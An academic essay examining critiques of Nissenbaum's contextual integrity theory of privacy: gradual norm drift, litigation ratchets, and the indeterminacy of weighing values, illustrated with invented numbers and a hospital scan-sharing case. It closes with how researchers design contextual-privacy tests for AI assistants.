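A presumption in favor of existing norms protects privacy only as long as those norms stay protective. Norms can change so slowly that nobody objects, and the benchmark for violations then changes with them. Critics say a society could lose most of its privacy through this norm drift without a single prima facie violation.

In *Privacy and the Question of Technology*, the legal scholar Lisa Austin (2003) warned that "we could become used to the various forms of public surveillance". As Prégent summarizes the argument, an analyst who takes entrenched norms as the benchmark cannot show that an entrenched practice involves a loss of privacy. Once people are used to a camera on every street, for example, the analyst may still dislike the cameras but cannot explain what is wrong with them in terms of privacy.

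Austin was probably answering the version of the theory that Nissenbaum (1998) had set out in the same journal, in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, since the best-known version, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, was not published until 2004. Nissenbaum had already raised the objection in the 1998 paper. She wrote that if the norms express only the conventions of the day, critics may say that people will eventually accept public surveillance and stop complaining about it.

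She answered that at least some of the norms must protect something of independent value to individuals or society. She took one such value from the philosopher James Rachels, who argued that people need to choose what they tell to whom to have different kinds of relationships. Another philosopher, Ferdinand Schoeman, gave the example of a woman who is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but keeps her sexuality from her family and coworkers in Sacramento. If cameras identified everyone at a march, the woman could no longer keep these parts of her life separate, even if most people had stopped minding the cameras.

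This gives an analyst a reason to criticize surveillance that people have accepted. But if a norm is justified by the value behind it, it is unclear why the norm itself matters. Nissenbaum could reply that norms settle what a doctor or a coworker may know, which a general value such as autonomy doesn't. A more practical difficulty is that these values count only in the evaluative step, which a practice that fits the current norm never reaches.

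### Four points a year

Diamantis describes how a company could deliberately exploit gradual shifts in norms. People notice an abrupt change and resist it. For example, when the software company Lotus proposed to sell a database called Marketplace: Households, the proposal drew 30,000 letters of protest. A company that changes its practices gradually may avoid this reaction. If nobody notices a departure from the norm, nobody sues, and once expectations have shifted, later changes are judged against the new practice.

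An example with invented numbers shows how far this could go. Suppose a company is scored on how freely it shares its customers' information, from 0 (it shares nothing) to 100 (it shares everything with anyone). Its score starts at 20 and rises 4 points a year. Customers object only when the score rises more than 5 points above what they are used to, and they get used to each new level within a year.

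| Year | Level | Rise above the accepted level | Flagged against the current norm? | Above a fixed limit of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | None | No | No |
| 1 | 24 | 4 | No | No |
| 2 | 28 | 4 | No | No |
| 3 | 32 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 60 | 4 | No | Yes |

After ten years, the level has tripled and nobody has flagged anything. A fixed limit of 30 would have stopped the company in the third year.

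The result depends on how quickly customers adapt. If their expectations lag two years behind the company's practice, then in the second year the company is at 28 while they still expect 20, and they object to the gap of 8 points. Customers will miss the change only if the yearly rise multiplied by the lag in years is at most 5. A company that added 1 point a year could succeed even if customers took five years to adapt, but it would need forty years to reach 60. Diamantis offers no measurements of how quickly people adapt.

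The tolerance of 5 points is also an assumption about how much people notice, since Nissenbaum's procedure contains no such allowance. If a supermarket starts sending its loyalty-card records to a health insurer, a careful analyst using the procedure will flag the new recipient even if no customer has noticed. Diamantis's argument is therefore strongest where enforcement depends on customers' complaints, as in the courtroom he imagines.

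Even so, a regulator who flagged every step might approve each one, because each adds little to what the company already does. Some changes also leave all five parameters unchanged. Suppose a car insurer records a driver's location once an hour, and later once a second. The sender, recipient, subject, type of information and condition stay the same, but the hourly record shows roughly which town she was in, while the later one shows that she parked outside a fertility clinic.

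Small intrusions are a problem for privacy law as well as for contextual integrity. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) argue in *Privacy Nicks* that American lawmakers, regulators and judges usually ask only whether a harm crosses a threshold. A technology does not cross it just by seeming creepy or by making future privacy problems more likely. A long series of minor intrusions can therefore go unaddressed even if the threshold never moves.

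### Trying again until a judge says yes

Diamantis's second mechanism is a ratchet, a device that turns only one way. It works even if the company's changes are easy to notice and the judges are impartial. Suppose courts have adopted contextual integrity as a legal rule, and a customer sues over a practice that is looser than the current norm. The judge can make two kinds of mistake.

If the judge wrongly forbids the practice, the company can change a detail and try again. Diamantis cites Facebook's constant testing of small variations in how it uses data. The customer can't redesign the practice to get a new hearing if the judge wrongly permits it. Meanwhile, people adapt to what the court has allowed. After some years, the practice fits the norm, and even a judge who made no mistakes would have to uphold it.

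Repeated attempts can get a practice permitted even if a correct judge would forbid it. As another illustration with invented numbers, suppose each attempt goes to a different judge, who has a 10 percent chance of wrongly permitting the practice, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and after twenty attempts it is about 88 percent. Better judges would only slow this down, since even with a 5 percent error rate the chance after twenty attempts is about 64 percent.

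These figures matter so much only because a wrong permission is permanent. Suppose instead that the company makes one attempt a year while the practice is forbidden, and that a court or legislature has a 10 percent chance each year of banning it again once it is permitted. In the long run, the practice would be legal about half the time. If the chance of a new ban were 30 percent, it would be legal about a quarter of the time.

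The calculation also assumes that no judge learns from earlier cases. Diamantis defends this by arguing that contextual integrity gives precedent little weight, since contexts vary so much that Nissenbaum wants analysts to judge them case by case. This is fair for rulings in different contexts, but a judge can still recognize last year's practice under a new name. Diamantis's scenario also favors the customer by letting them sue, which most American privacy statutes do not allow individuals to do.

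A company could also keep trying under a rule based on consent, until some judge wrongly found that its customers had agreed. But that ruling would still be wrong, and a later judge could find that the customers never agreed, even if they had since got used to the practice. Diamantis therefore considers consent less vulnerable to shifting attitudes, though he allows that contextual integrity may erode privacy more slowly than rival theories do.

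Consent may be a less stable baseline in practice. *Re-Reading Westin* (Austin, 2019) warns that protecting a narrow idea of individual control can mean ignoring "a more general and systematic erosion of privacy". Austin urges attention to public norms and infrastructure as well as to individuals. If every shop, bus company and clinic in a town requires customers to click "I agree", a resident may consent each time and still have no way to buy groceries unobserved.

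### Helicopters and driving records

In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not conducted an illegal search when he looked into a man's greenhouse from a helicopter at 400 feet and saw what he thought were marijuana plants. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result in a separate opinion, reasoning that people cannot reasonably expect to be free from observation at altitudes where the public travels regularly. Nissenbaum reads her opinion to mean that aircraft had changed the norms of privacy from aerial observation.

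The case shows how a legal protection can shrink without anybody deciding to reduce it. People made flying routine by traveling, without intending to let the police look into greenhouses. But the case is evidence about the law, and it doesn't show that homeowners had stopped minding police flying over their gardens.

Contextual integrity would arguably have resisted this shift better than O'Connor's test did. Ordinary flights may have established that passengers can glimpse a greenhouse, but a police officer looking for evidence is a different recipient, so an analyst could flag his observation no matter how many passengers had flown over.

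In Nissenbaum's second example, people became more exposed although the rule stayed the same. Birth, marriage, property and court records have long been public in the United States, but anyone who wanted them had to travel to an office and copy them out, and that effort protected people even though no law did. Once governments computerized the records, a stranger could get them in moments. Anyone could still ask for them, as before, so an analyst who compared only the five parameters might find nothing new. The New Jersey Supreme Court, however, acknowledged in two cases that the form of a record may affect how public it is.

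Drift can be reversed, as the history of driving records shows. State motor vehicle departments routinely collected drivers' details, and there was a widespread trade in the computerized records. After a man used driving records to trace the actress Rebecca Schaeffer and murdered her, public indignation led Congress to pass the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the sale of such records, though critics thought it too weak. The ratchet is therefore not strictly one-way. Still, it took a murder and an act of Congress to undo part of a practice that had spread with little notice, which fits Diamantis's view that people respond more readily to shocks than to gradual change.

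### Whether contexts can stop the slide

Nissenbaum acknowledges in her 2010 book, in a sentence Diamantis quotes, that her framework "appears to provide no buffer against insidious shifts in practice". Later in the book, she hopes that the robust structure of contexts and the effectiveness of their norms will stop a society from giving up its privacy bit by bit. Diamantis rejects this answer because even entrenched norms can change.

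Her reply is stronger than that in a context such as health care. Suppose the clinic that shares appointment records with a local company had confirmed only that an employee kept an appointment in the first year, then added the time in the second and the department in the third. At each step, someone in the clinic would have a reason to object. The doctors have a professional duty of confidentiality and may lose their licenses if they ignore it. They will also see gaps in their schedules if frightened patients stay away. And the purpose of curing illness doesn't change just because the company has got used to receiving the records.

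The supermarket has no such defenses, since shops have few explicit norms about information and cashiers take no oath of secrecy. Shopping can also serve its purposes under heavy surveillance, because people still need to buy food. If the insurer uses the loyalty-card records to raise a man's premium, the harm occurs outside the supermarket, and neither he nor the cashier is likely to connect it with his groceries. Nissenbaum's reply is therefore weakest in commercial settings, where companies have the most to gain from changing norms in small steps.

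Purposes can also drift, though probably more slowly than norms. Prégent notes that an observer could already describe efficient diagnosis and getting drugs to market quickly as values of America's largely market-based health care system. If most people came to see health care this way, its purposes would no longer count so clearly against sharing patients' records with drug companies.

Even fixed purposes cannot stop norms from shifting gradually if nobody checks practices against them. To catch such shifts, an analyst could compare each practice with both the current norm and the norm of five years ago. In the illustration, this would reveal a gap of 8 points by the second year and prompt an evaluation. If the evaluation approved the change, the new level would become the benchmark, so legitimate changes could still go ahead. The method requires a record of past norms, which researchers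 could build cheaply by repeating their surveys.

### The cost of a fixed limit

A fixed limit would stop the ratchet more reliably. In 2020, Portland, Oregon, passed what CNN called the broadest ban on facial recognition in the United States. Diamantis cites the ban when he suggests that some practices should be off limits no matter how used to them people become. A ban also leaves less room for the errors that drive the ratchet, since it is easier to tell whether a camera recognizes faces than whether recognizing faces suits a context.

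However, a limit stops good changes along with bad ones. Suppose a state had barred hospitals in 1970 from sending a patient's record to another institution without a signed form. The rule would have kept records from data brokers, but it would also have kept a stroke patient's list of medicines from an emergency doctor in the next town, because an unconscious patient can't sign. Both flows might score 45 on the scale, so a limit of 30 would block both, although an analyst who considers the recipient and the purpose can tell them apart. Legislators could write an exception for emergencies, then others for epidemics and research, and the law would come to resemble a set of contextual norms.

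A limit also preserves the judgment of the people who wrote it. If a state had banned employees from disclosing one another's pay, the furniture company's upholsterers could not legally have set up their spreadsheet. Under contextual integrity, they could at least have defended it.

Legislators can change a limit, but somebody has to propose the change, and opponents can then argue against it, whereas norms can drift without a proposal. A limit is therefore most attractive where a practice does serious harm that is hard to undo, as when a company releases people's genetic data. It is less attractive for a new practice whose uses people are still discovering.

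### Too conservative and too permissive

Prégent reports two worries that seem to contradict each other. Van de Poel thinks contextual integrity preserves old norms, including unjust ones, whereas Austin thinks it allows them to change too easily. Both can be right, because contextual integrity compares a new practice only with the current norm and does not measure how far that norm has already shifted.

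The furniture company could have both problems. The pay spreadsheet appears in a single day, so an analyst flags it, although it helps two underpaid women. Meanwhile, the company records how much its office staff use their computers, first by the day, then by the hour, and eventually by the minute. Each change is small, so nobody objects. On the scale used earlier, an analyst would flag a sudden, beneficial rise of 10 points but not a harmful rise of 40 points over ten years.

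The two problems can also reinforce each other. After ten years, recording by the minute is the entrenched norm. The presumption in favor of entrenched norms now protects the company, and a clerk who wants to go back to daily totals has to overcome it.

An analyst can reject this result by going back to the reasons for the presumption. The clerks never agreed to records they hadn't noticed, so the new norm is not a settled compromise. O'Neill's rule that newer norms deserve less deference also helps, because a norm that changes every year is always new. In the illustration, the level of 60 is the latest step in a ten-year climb, while the level of 20 may have lasted for decades. But both arguments require knowing the norm's history, and the five parameters describe only the present flow.

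## Weighing values when a norm has been broken

An analyst who has settled which context applies and checked that its norm has not drifted may still not know what to do about a practice that breaks the norm. Step 4 of Nissenbaum's procedure only flags the practice. In step 5, the analyst evaluates whether the practice is justified, and several critics think two careful analysts can complete this step and reach opposite answers.

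### A list without a ranking

The evaluation covers the interests of the people affected, general moral and political values, and the purposes of the context. Diamantis collects the general values from Nissenbaum's writings: preventing harm, informational inequality, autonomy, freedom, important human relationships, democracy, free speech, the pursuit of wealth, efficiency, security and "other social values". Because of the last entry, an analyst can never be sure that the list is complete.

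People also disagree about what values such as democracy and efficiency mean. Diamantis asks whether democracy requires following the will that people express or the will they would have on reflection, and whether efficiency puts any limit on who gains and who loses. An analyst could invoke democracy to defend or oppose a city's decision to publish the names of everyone who signs a petition. Publication lets voters see who is behind a campaign, but some residents will be afraid to sign.

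Even analysts who agreed on the list and the definitions would not know how to combine the values. Nissenbaum does not say whether autonomy outranks security, or how large a gain in one would make up for a loss in the other. According to Diamantis, she also does not say whether a context's purposes matter more or less than general values. He cites a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court thought that a law telling the president to balance just three factors left his discretion "virtually unfettered".

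Nissenbaum added the purposes of contexts to the general values because she considered purposes, such as curing illness, more concrete. In her 2010 book, she complained that appeals to universal values take place in the "stratospheres of abstraction". She wrote in 2019 that purposes define the essence of a context and that she had not emphasized them enough, but in the same passage she called them the part of a context that people most often dispute.

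Her presumption in favor of entrenched norms settles ties, but an analyst can't recognize a tie without knowing how much each value counts.

### A hospital and a diagnostic model

Suppose a hospital gives a technology firm ten years of chest scans, and the diagnoses doctors made from them, without asking the patients. The firm will train a model to detect lung cancer and sell it to other hospitals. The hospital is the sender, the firm is the recipient, the patients are the subjects, and a commercial contract has replaced confidentiality as the transmission principle. The practice is therefore a prima facie violation.

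Three considerations matter most in the evaluation. Patients who hear about the deal may trust the hospital less and hold back information or stay away. Doctors who use the model may find tumors earlier and cure more people. The gains will be unequal, since the patients supplied the scans but the firm keeps the profit, and hospitals in poor districts may be unable to afford the model.

An analyst could score each consideration from −5 to +5. If the scores were, hypothetically, −3 for patient trust, +4 for better cures and −2 for unequal gain, the verdict would depend on how the analyst weighted each consideration.

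| Weighting | Patient trust | Better cures | Unequal gain | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | −3 | +4 | −2 | −1 | Reject |
| Cures count double | −3 | +8 | −2 | +3 | Accept |
| Trust counts double | −6 | +4 | −2 | −4 | Reject |

If the other two weights stay at 1, any weight on cures above 1.25 makes the total positive and reverses the verdict. Few people could say whether they value cures 1.2 or 1.3 times as much as trust, yet 1.2 means rejecting the deal and 1.3 means accepting it.

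The purpose of health care does not settle the matter either, because trust and cures both serve health. Patients may get treatment too late because they no longer trust the hospital or because nobody noticed a tumor on their scan.

Better evidence could settle the factual part of the disagreement, but not the question of whose health counts. If researchers measured both effects and found that 20 people a year would die because they stayed away, while the model would save 60, the deal would serve health on a simple count of lives. But the 20 are patients of this hospital, which used their scans without asking, and the 60 may live in other cities. This is the disagreement Nissenbaum describes between those who put the individual patient first and those who put average health first.

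### Persuasion and right answers

In *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* (2019), the sociologist Rule argues that Nissenbaum's theory cannot deliver the standard it promises for separating justified disclosures from unjustified ones. He thinks most social norms are volatile and contested, especially in privacy, where things change quickly. In his view, any context allows many readings of its "correct" norms, and people tend to choose the one that best fits the values they already hold.

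Rule makes the same complaint about the evaluation. He calls terms such as justice, fairness and democracy textbook examples of concepts whose meaning people will always dispute. Prégent quotes him as saying that an evaluation based on a context's values is more likely to amount to "friendly persuasion" than to reveal a single right answer.

The legal scholar Michael Birnhack had raised a similar doubt in a 2011 review of Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context*. He wrote that the procedure seems neutral but requires normative judgments at many of its stages, and that these inevitably depend on "the eyes of the beholder". He also praised the book, and its publisher quotes his view that it signals the start of a new paradigm.

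Rule and Birnhack are probably right that the evaluation depends on judgment, but disagreement among analysts doesn't always show that the theory is indeterminate. One analyst may have made a mistake, such as forgetting the hospitals that can't afford the model. The theory is indeterminate only if it permits both answers when neither analyst has made a mistake. The hospital case supports the charge of indeterminacy because the analysts in the table use the same scores and differ only over weights that the theory doesn't supply.

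Defenders could point out that people who use the theory often agree. Diamantis lists some of their conclusions, which he says privacy scholars widely share: Google Street View should not show people's faces, access to computerized public records should have limits, and Facebook should not use messages between friends to target manipulative advertisements. But this agreement is weak evidence for the procedure if the scholars would have agreed without it. A better test would be to ask people with very different politics to judge the same cases before and after working through the steps, and see if their answers moved closer together.

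Rule also says the theory's flexibility has made it attractive to policymakers who want to defuse conflicts between privacy advocates and companies with new uses for personal data. The White House's "Respect for Context" principle, which Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation both welcomed, fits this explanation.

### What American health care is for

Rule's doubts also apply to the purposes of contexts, which are supposed to make the evaluation more definite. Nissenbaum says that the prevailing values of American health care include relieving suffering, curing illness and promoting the health of individuals and the population. Prégent, following Rule, replies that most of the system runs on a free-market model, so someone observing how it works could argue that its dominant values are efficient diagnosis, getting drugs and treatments to market quickly, and good communication between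 branches such as doctors and pharmacists.

The two accounts lead to different conclusions about the hospital's scans. If health care exists to heal, the loss of patients' trust is a serious objection to the deal. If it exists to diagnose efficiently and bring products to market, the deal is close to an ideal example of what the system should do, and patients' reluctance is mainly an obstacle.

Prégent traces the dispute to an unanswered question about method. She observes in a footnote that Nissenbaum's procedure does not tell an analyst whether to use the values that prevail in a context or those that should, though Nissenbaum generally seems to identify the latter. Rule describes the same problem as a move from knowledge of how society is to "normative directions for social practice as it ought to be".

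An analyst who infers a context's purposes from current practice can support them with evidence, but is much less able to criticize that practice. If hospitals come to sell records routinely, selling records will start to look like part of what hospitals are for. An analyst who prescribes the purposes can still criticize the practice, but has to argue for the prescription, and someone who rejects those purposes has no reason to accept the verdict.

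A defender can look for a middle course by asking what people must assume for a practice to make sense. Efficient diagnosis is valuable because a diagnosis helps someone get well, and a drug that reached the market quickly but cured nobody would be no achievement for medicine. Speed and efficiency matter because they serve healing, not the other way round. This is a good reason to treat healing as the purpose of medicine even in a country where hospitals compete for customers.

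The argument works less well for disagreements among people who all accept healing as the purpose of medicine. Nissenbaum notes that some people think health care should be distributed according to need, regardless of ability to pay, while others disagree. She also notes that some think doctors should respect whatever path a patient chooses, while others think doctors have a right and a duty to steer the patient. Each side in these disputes can explain why its view makes sense of medicine.

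These disputes affect the hospital's case. If care according to need is one of health care's purposes, then selling the model only to rich hospitals conflicts with both the purposes of the context and the general value of equality. An analyst might count the unequal gain once, or once under each heading. Counting it twice would make it −4 and lower the total under equal weights to −5 + 4 − 2 = −3. Nissenbaum gives no rule against this.

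### An open standard in court

Diamantis asks what would happen if judges had to apply the theory as law. He works in the tradition of legal realism, which studies how people who apply the law actually decide, rather than what the correct answer is. He assumes that judges are neutral and conscientious but have biases and preferences like everyone else, and he thinks a concrete decision process filters these out better than an open-ended one.

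His argument is that an open standard favors the side with more money.

1. When a rule is clear, even an excellent lawyer can do little to change the result.
2. When a judge has to choose among values and descriptions, the result depends more on how lawyers frame the case and develop the facts.
3. That work is expensive, and in privacy cases the company can usually pay for more of it than the person suing.
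4. So over many cases, an open standard will favor companies even if no judge does.

Diamantis adds that the theory would favor companies even if a correct answer existed, because finding it would be complicated. Nissenbaum herself wrote that only a handful of experts could piece together a full account of some important information flows. He expects most of those experts to work for whoever pays them the most.

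Companies also have the advantage that they tend to want the same thing in every case, whereas individuals have different priorities and no common strategy. Companies also design the apps and platforms, which affects how a judge later sees the relationship, and write the privacy policies. In an unfamiliar setting, a judge may find that the policy is the only written record of what both sides expected, so it could regain some of the influence that Nissenbaum wanted to take from it.

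Lawyers for the firm with the hospital's scans might need only a small change in the weights or scores. They could commission a study of the lives the model would save and argue that cures deserve a little more weight than trust. Or they could offer expert testimony that few patients would stay away, so the score for trust should be −1, which would bring the total under equal weights to +1. A patient suing alone would have trouble paying for her own study.

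The argument is plausible, but Diamantis's evidence for it is indirect. He cites work on how corporate lawyers exploit loopholes, on tax avoidance and on poor people who go to court without a lawyer. None of it compares open standards with clear rules in privacy cases. The tax example suggests the opposite of his conclusion, since tax codes contain some of the most detailed rules in the law and rich taxpayers still find the gaps. A well-advised company can work out from a precise rule exactly how far it may go. Someone applying an open standard can condemn a scheme that follows the letter of the rules but defeats their purpose.

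American privacy law has already given companies a fairly clear rule. Diamantis describes how they could collect and use data almost as they liked, as long as they disclosed this in their terms of service. The rule's clarity did not help consumers, who could not realistically read the terms. Whether a standard is open or precise may therefore matter less than what it requires and who has to prove a breach.

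His argument also assumes neutral judges, which he considers generous to Nissenbaum. He says a realist would expect many judges to lean toward business, and the more room a theory leaves judges, the more easily they can justify decisions they already favor. An open standard gives judges who favor privacy the same room, so this objection depends on which kind of judge is more common.

### Clear answers from rival theories

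Diamantis accepts that other theories of privacy also leave cases undecided, but he argues that contextual integrity is more indeterminate. A theory based on consent has at least some clear violations, such as a company never telling its customers what it does with their data. Under a theory that protects whatever is not public, reading the diary beside someone's bed without good reason is clearly a violation, but he suggests that a judge applying contextual integrity would have to consider how efficiency, security and every other relevant value bear on the case before deciding it.

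But an analyst can consider a value and quickly dismiss it. If a hospital porter photographs a singer's medical chart and sells the picture to a gossip magazine, an analyst can consider the porter's income, the readers' curiosity and the freedom of the press, and still readily condemn the sale. The interests, the general values and the purposes of health care all count heavily against it. Diamantis hedges his claim that there are no clear-cut violations, and this case suggests that the claim is too strong.

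He also says that contextual integrity must be less determinate "as a purely mathematical matter" because it has more contested values to balance. This does not follow, because an extra value can make a verdict more secure if it supports the same conclusion as the others. In the hospital case, counting only trust and cures gives a total of +1 under equal weights. Adding inequality changes the answer, but the calculation is just as definite. The number of values matters when they conflict and nobody has fixed their weights, which is common in the cases that reach a court.

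Theories of consent are less clear than the example of the silent company implies. People rarely dispute whether a company that said nothing got consent, but they do dispute whether a customer who clicked a button agreed to the sentence on page 30. Kar and Yu (2025), in *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy*, propose a method for deciding which parts of a privacy policy add enforceable terms to a contract and which are boilerplate. Lawyers would not need such a method if clicking "I agree" had an obvious meaning. An article on health technologies in the Washington University Law Review calls the substitution of consent for real choice a "consent myth".

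Birnhack, who found contextual integrity too dependent on the beholder, has since defended the rival view that people should decide for themselves whether, when and how to disclose their data (*In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)*, 2024). He reports that privacy scholars blame this view for much of the confusion in the field, and he concedes that people have little control in practice, especially against companies that depend on data.

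Rival theories would not make the hospital's case easy. If the admission form said that the hospital may use records "to improve care", it would be unclear whether patients who signed it had agreed to a sale. American law long treated information as public once a person had shared it with a third party. That version of the distinction between public and private gives a clearer answer, but under it a patient would lose her privacy by showing her chest to a radiologist, so a theory that gives definite answers in more cases can also get more of them wrong.

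Contextual integrity probably leaves more disputes open than a strict consent rule does. That is a disadvantage in court, because people need to know in advance what they may do. It matters less for a researcher or a hospital board, who can take the time to work out why a case is hard.

### Reasons that the purposes exclude

Nissenbaum can also reply that the purposes of a context limit which arguments count, even when they do not settle the dispute. Her 2015 objection to letting a business model define the context also applies at step 5. The firm cannot argue that the deal serves health care because it will please investors, and has to show that the model will help patients.

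This restriction lets an analyst reject a sale of the same scans to a life insurer that wants to charge sick people more, because the sale does nothing for anyone's health. The sale would be hard to defend even if the analyst gave efficiency a lot of weight.

However, the restriction applies only to the third layer of the evaluation. The firm's profit still counts as an interest in the first layer, and Diamantis's list of general values includes the pursuit of wealth. A company that lost the argument about purposes could therefore appeal to either of these instead. The purposes would exclude such reasons only if they took priority over the other layers. Nissenbaum does not state such a rule, although she sometimes reasons as if she accepted one, as when she defended the reporting of infectious diseases without relying on a general trade-off.

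Her 2019 article helps explain why. She objects to the common idea that society must trade privacy for security, convenience or public health. That makes sense only if privacy means stopping the flow of information. If privacy means appropriate flow, a flow that serves public health may be appropriate, in which case nobody has given up any privacy. An analyst who approved the hospital deal would therefore be concluding that the flow respects the patients' privacy, rather than sacrificing their privacy to medical progress.

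Some patients would find that conclusion hard to accept. A woman whose scans went to the firm without her knowledge might agree that the model was worth having and still insist that she had lost something. On Nissenbaum's definition, she has to say either that the flow was inappropriate or that her complaint is not about privacy. Under this definition, people can't assume that privacy and progress always conflict, but the analyst has to weigh trust against cures with or without it.

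### The use of an unfinished answer

Rule's conclusion that the evaluation is only friendly persuasion might not trouble a defender much, since people settle many moral questions by persuasion. Nissenbaum (2007) complained that many philosophical theories leave people "in the lurch" when they face real conflicts, so that interest groups fight for the policies that suit them in a "free-for-all of preferences". She wanted a framework for identifying the changes that matter and interpreting their importance, and such a framework can be useful without giving everyone the same answer.

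Before the analysis, one member of the hospital's board might say the deal over the scans is a betrayal, while another says it will save lives. Afterwards, they know that they agree about the likely effects and differ over how much weight to give trust relative to cures. They also know that most of the harm comes from the firm's profits and the patients' ignorance, both of which can be changed.

The board could ask patients for permission and require the firm to supply the model free to hospitals in poor districts. Some patients would refuse, so the model might be slightly worse. If the new scores were −1 for trust, +3 for cures and 0 for unequal gain, the total would be +2 under equal weights. The board would now reject the deal only if it gave trust more than three times the weight of cures. The two members might both accept the new deal without agreeing on how to rank the values.

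This is the best reply to the charge of indeterminacy for anyone who can change the practice. A judge usually has fewer options. She can sometimes attach conditions to an order, but often she has to rule either that the hospital wronged the woman who sued or that it did not. Rule's criticism is therefore less of a problem for defenders who want the theory to guide design and policy than for those who want courts to enforce it.

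### When people stay away

One proposal would add something measurable to the evaluation. Georgetown University's notice *CCT Adjunct Faculty Mark MacCarthy's paper published in I/S* explains the problem behind the proposal. Privacy policy has usually followed either economists, who weigh an intrusion's harms against its gains, or human rights lawyers, who treat privacy as a right that overrides ordinary economic interests. A third view, which the notice associates mainly with Nissenbaum, treats privacy as part of the structure of society, but policymakers have found it hard to apply.

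MacCarthy (2017), in *Privacy Policy and Contextual Harm*, defines harm to a context as what happens when people avoid its practices. His examples come from witness privileges, the rules that let certain people refuse to reveal in court what someone told a priest, lawyer, psychotherapist, reporter or doctor in confidence. A client who expected her lawyer to testify against her would tell the lawyer less and would get worse advice. MacCarthy proposes that policymakers consider restricting any information flow that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm of this kind. He also applies the idea to genetic information, student records and social networks.

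The hospital could apply this test by comparing attendance at lung screening before and after the deal became public, and doing the same at a similar hospital that kept its scans. A sharp fall at the first hospital alone would show harm to the context, even if people disagreed about what trust means. The change in attendance would replace the guess of −3 with a number that both sides can check.

MacCarthy's measure, however, counts harm to the context only when people avoid health care. It therefore leaves out the death of a man whose tumor nobody saw on his scan, and it favors confidentiality without showing that confidentiality matters more than cures. It also does not register the unequal gain when a hospital's deal enriches a firm, because patients will probably keep coming.

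People may also keep coming because they have no choice or do not know how their information is used. A woman with chest pains will call an ambulance whatever the hospital does with her records, and a secret deal will not frighten anyone until it becomes public. MacCarthy accepts that a flow can be objectionable even if it causes no contextual harm, and says a full theory will also need human rights and utilitarian reasoning. An analyst who adds them has to decide again how much each counts.

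His comparison with witness privileges suggests another way to reduce the uncertainty. When a court protects a confidence, the trial may lose evidence that would have helped it find the truth, so protecting one context can harm another. MacCarthy considers such conflicts increasingly urgent because companies can combine data from many settings. Nissenbaum wrote in 2010 that she could think of no way to deal with conflicts between contexts except case by case. But a privilege settles the conflict in advance for a whole class of conversations, usually with some exceptions. Lawmakers could evaluate a type of information flow once, in public, and give judges the result as a rule. They would still have to choose between the values, but the woman suing the hospital would not have to pay to argue the question in court.

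### Three repairs and their price

Diamantis ends with three changes that would make the theory more definite, and doubts whether the result would still be contextual integrity.

An analyst could commit to describing every context from one party's point of view, whether the data subject's, the sender's or the recipient's. Since the theory's supporters worry most about consumers, Diamantis expects them to choose the data subject's. In the hospital case, the context would then be treatment, because that is what the patients came for, and the analyst would set aside the market account of health care.

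Diamantis notes that people on the same side can also differ. Some visit Facebook to see friends, others to sell furniture or organize a campaign. Among the hospital's patients, a man with lung cancer might want the firm to have every scan it can get. The subject can also be the wrong person to favor. If patients report a surgeon's mistakes to a medical board, the surgeon is the subject of the information, and he may sincerely regard the operating room as a private place. Favoring the subject would mean, as with the Google search, that a context is no longer something people share. It would not settle how to weigh the values either, since patients too want both trust and cures.

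Supporters of contextual integrity could shorten the list of values or rank them. Diamantis gives the example of a rule that puts dignity first unless a great deal of efficiency or security is at stake. He suggests that other laws might protect equality and democracy better. People would still disagree about what dignity means and how much efficiency or security counts as a great deal.

The hospital case shows that shortening the list of values can change a verdict as well as clarify it. If equality law deals with the unequal gain, the analyst weighs only −3 for trust against +4 for cures, and the deal now passes with equal weights. But equality law might never deal with the unequal gain, because charging a high price for a diagnostic model is generally legal. Anyone who shortens the list for clarity therefore has to check that somebody is responsible for the values they removed.

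Diamantis fears that ranking values would reduce the evaluation to a single moral principle and make contexts nearly irrelevant, but the ranking could differ between contexts. He mentions that some legal scholars already use the values of their own field in the evaluation, such as those of bankruptcy law in disputes over customer data. Doctors, patients and legislators could likewise agree that in health care no gain in efficiency justifies a disclosure that drives patients away, while the ranking might be different in banking. The evaluation would then still depend on context, but somebody would have to settle the disputes about each context's purposes that Nissenbaum left open, and the most powerful members of the field may do so.

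Diamantis discusses prohibiting some practices everywhere, such as facial recognition in public places. A ban would remove all indeterminacy about the practices it covers. He thinks American regulators are already moving in this direction, because the Federal Trade Commission has identified data practices that it presumes to be unfair or deceptive even when a privacy policy mentions them.

A prohibition that applies in every context would mean giving up Nissenbaum's claim that prescriptions about privacy always hold within a particular context. Like any fixed limit, a prohibition also blocks beneficial uses. The evaluation of practices that nobody has prohibited would remain as indeterminate as before.

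Prohibitions nonetheless require the smallest change to the theory, because an analyst can check a short list before step 1 and then follow the procedure as usual. Nissenbaum's own method could help to write the list. A practice that fails the evaluation in hospitals, schools, shops and courts, under any reasonable weights, is a good candidate for a general ban. The sale of the hospital's scans isn't one, because a small shift in the weights changes the verdict. A legislature would therefore do better to set conditions on such deals than to prohibit them.

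## Contextual norms in tests of language models

A hospital board can spend a month weighing patients' trust against better cures, but an AI assistant that handles someone's email decides what to disclose within seconds, many times a day, and nobody reviews most of its decisions. To test whether such an assistant respects privacy, researchers need many cases and a correct answer for each. Several groups have based these answers on contextual integrity, which requires them to decide in advance which norm applies to each case. The theory's critics doubt that anyone can do this reliably.

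### Scenario, label and score

A test item starts with a scenario that specifies all five parameters. Suppose a tenant asks her assistant to write to her landlord and request two more weeks to pay the rent. She is the subject and, through the assistant, the sender. The landlord is the recipient, and the transmission principle is that a tenant who wants extra time gives a reason. The types of information come from her inbox, which the assistant can read. It shows that she lost three weeks' wages after a knee operation and sees a therapist on Tuesdays.

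Someone then labels each possible disclosure. The lost wages belong in the letter, but the therapist does not. The operation is harder to label, because it explains the lost wages and might win the landlord's sympathy, but many tenants would rather not discuss their health with a landlord. The designers have to pick a label or leave the operation out of the scoring. After the assistant writes the letter, a program or a second language model checks which facts appear in it and computes a score.

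Test designers rarely struggle to tell contexts apart, because they write the scenarios and can state, for example, that a letter concerns housing. This is harder when people use an assistant for real messages, some of which belong to two contexts at once.

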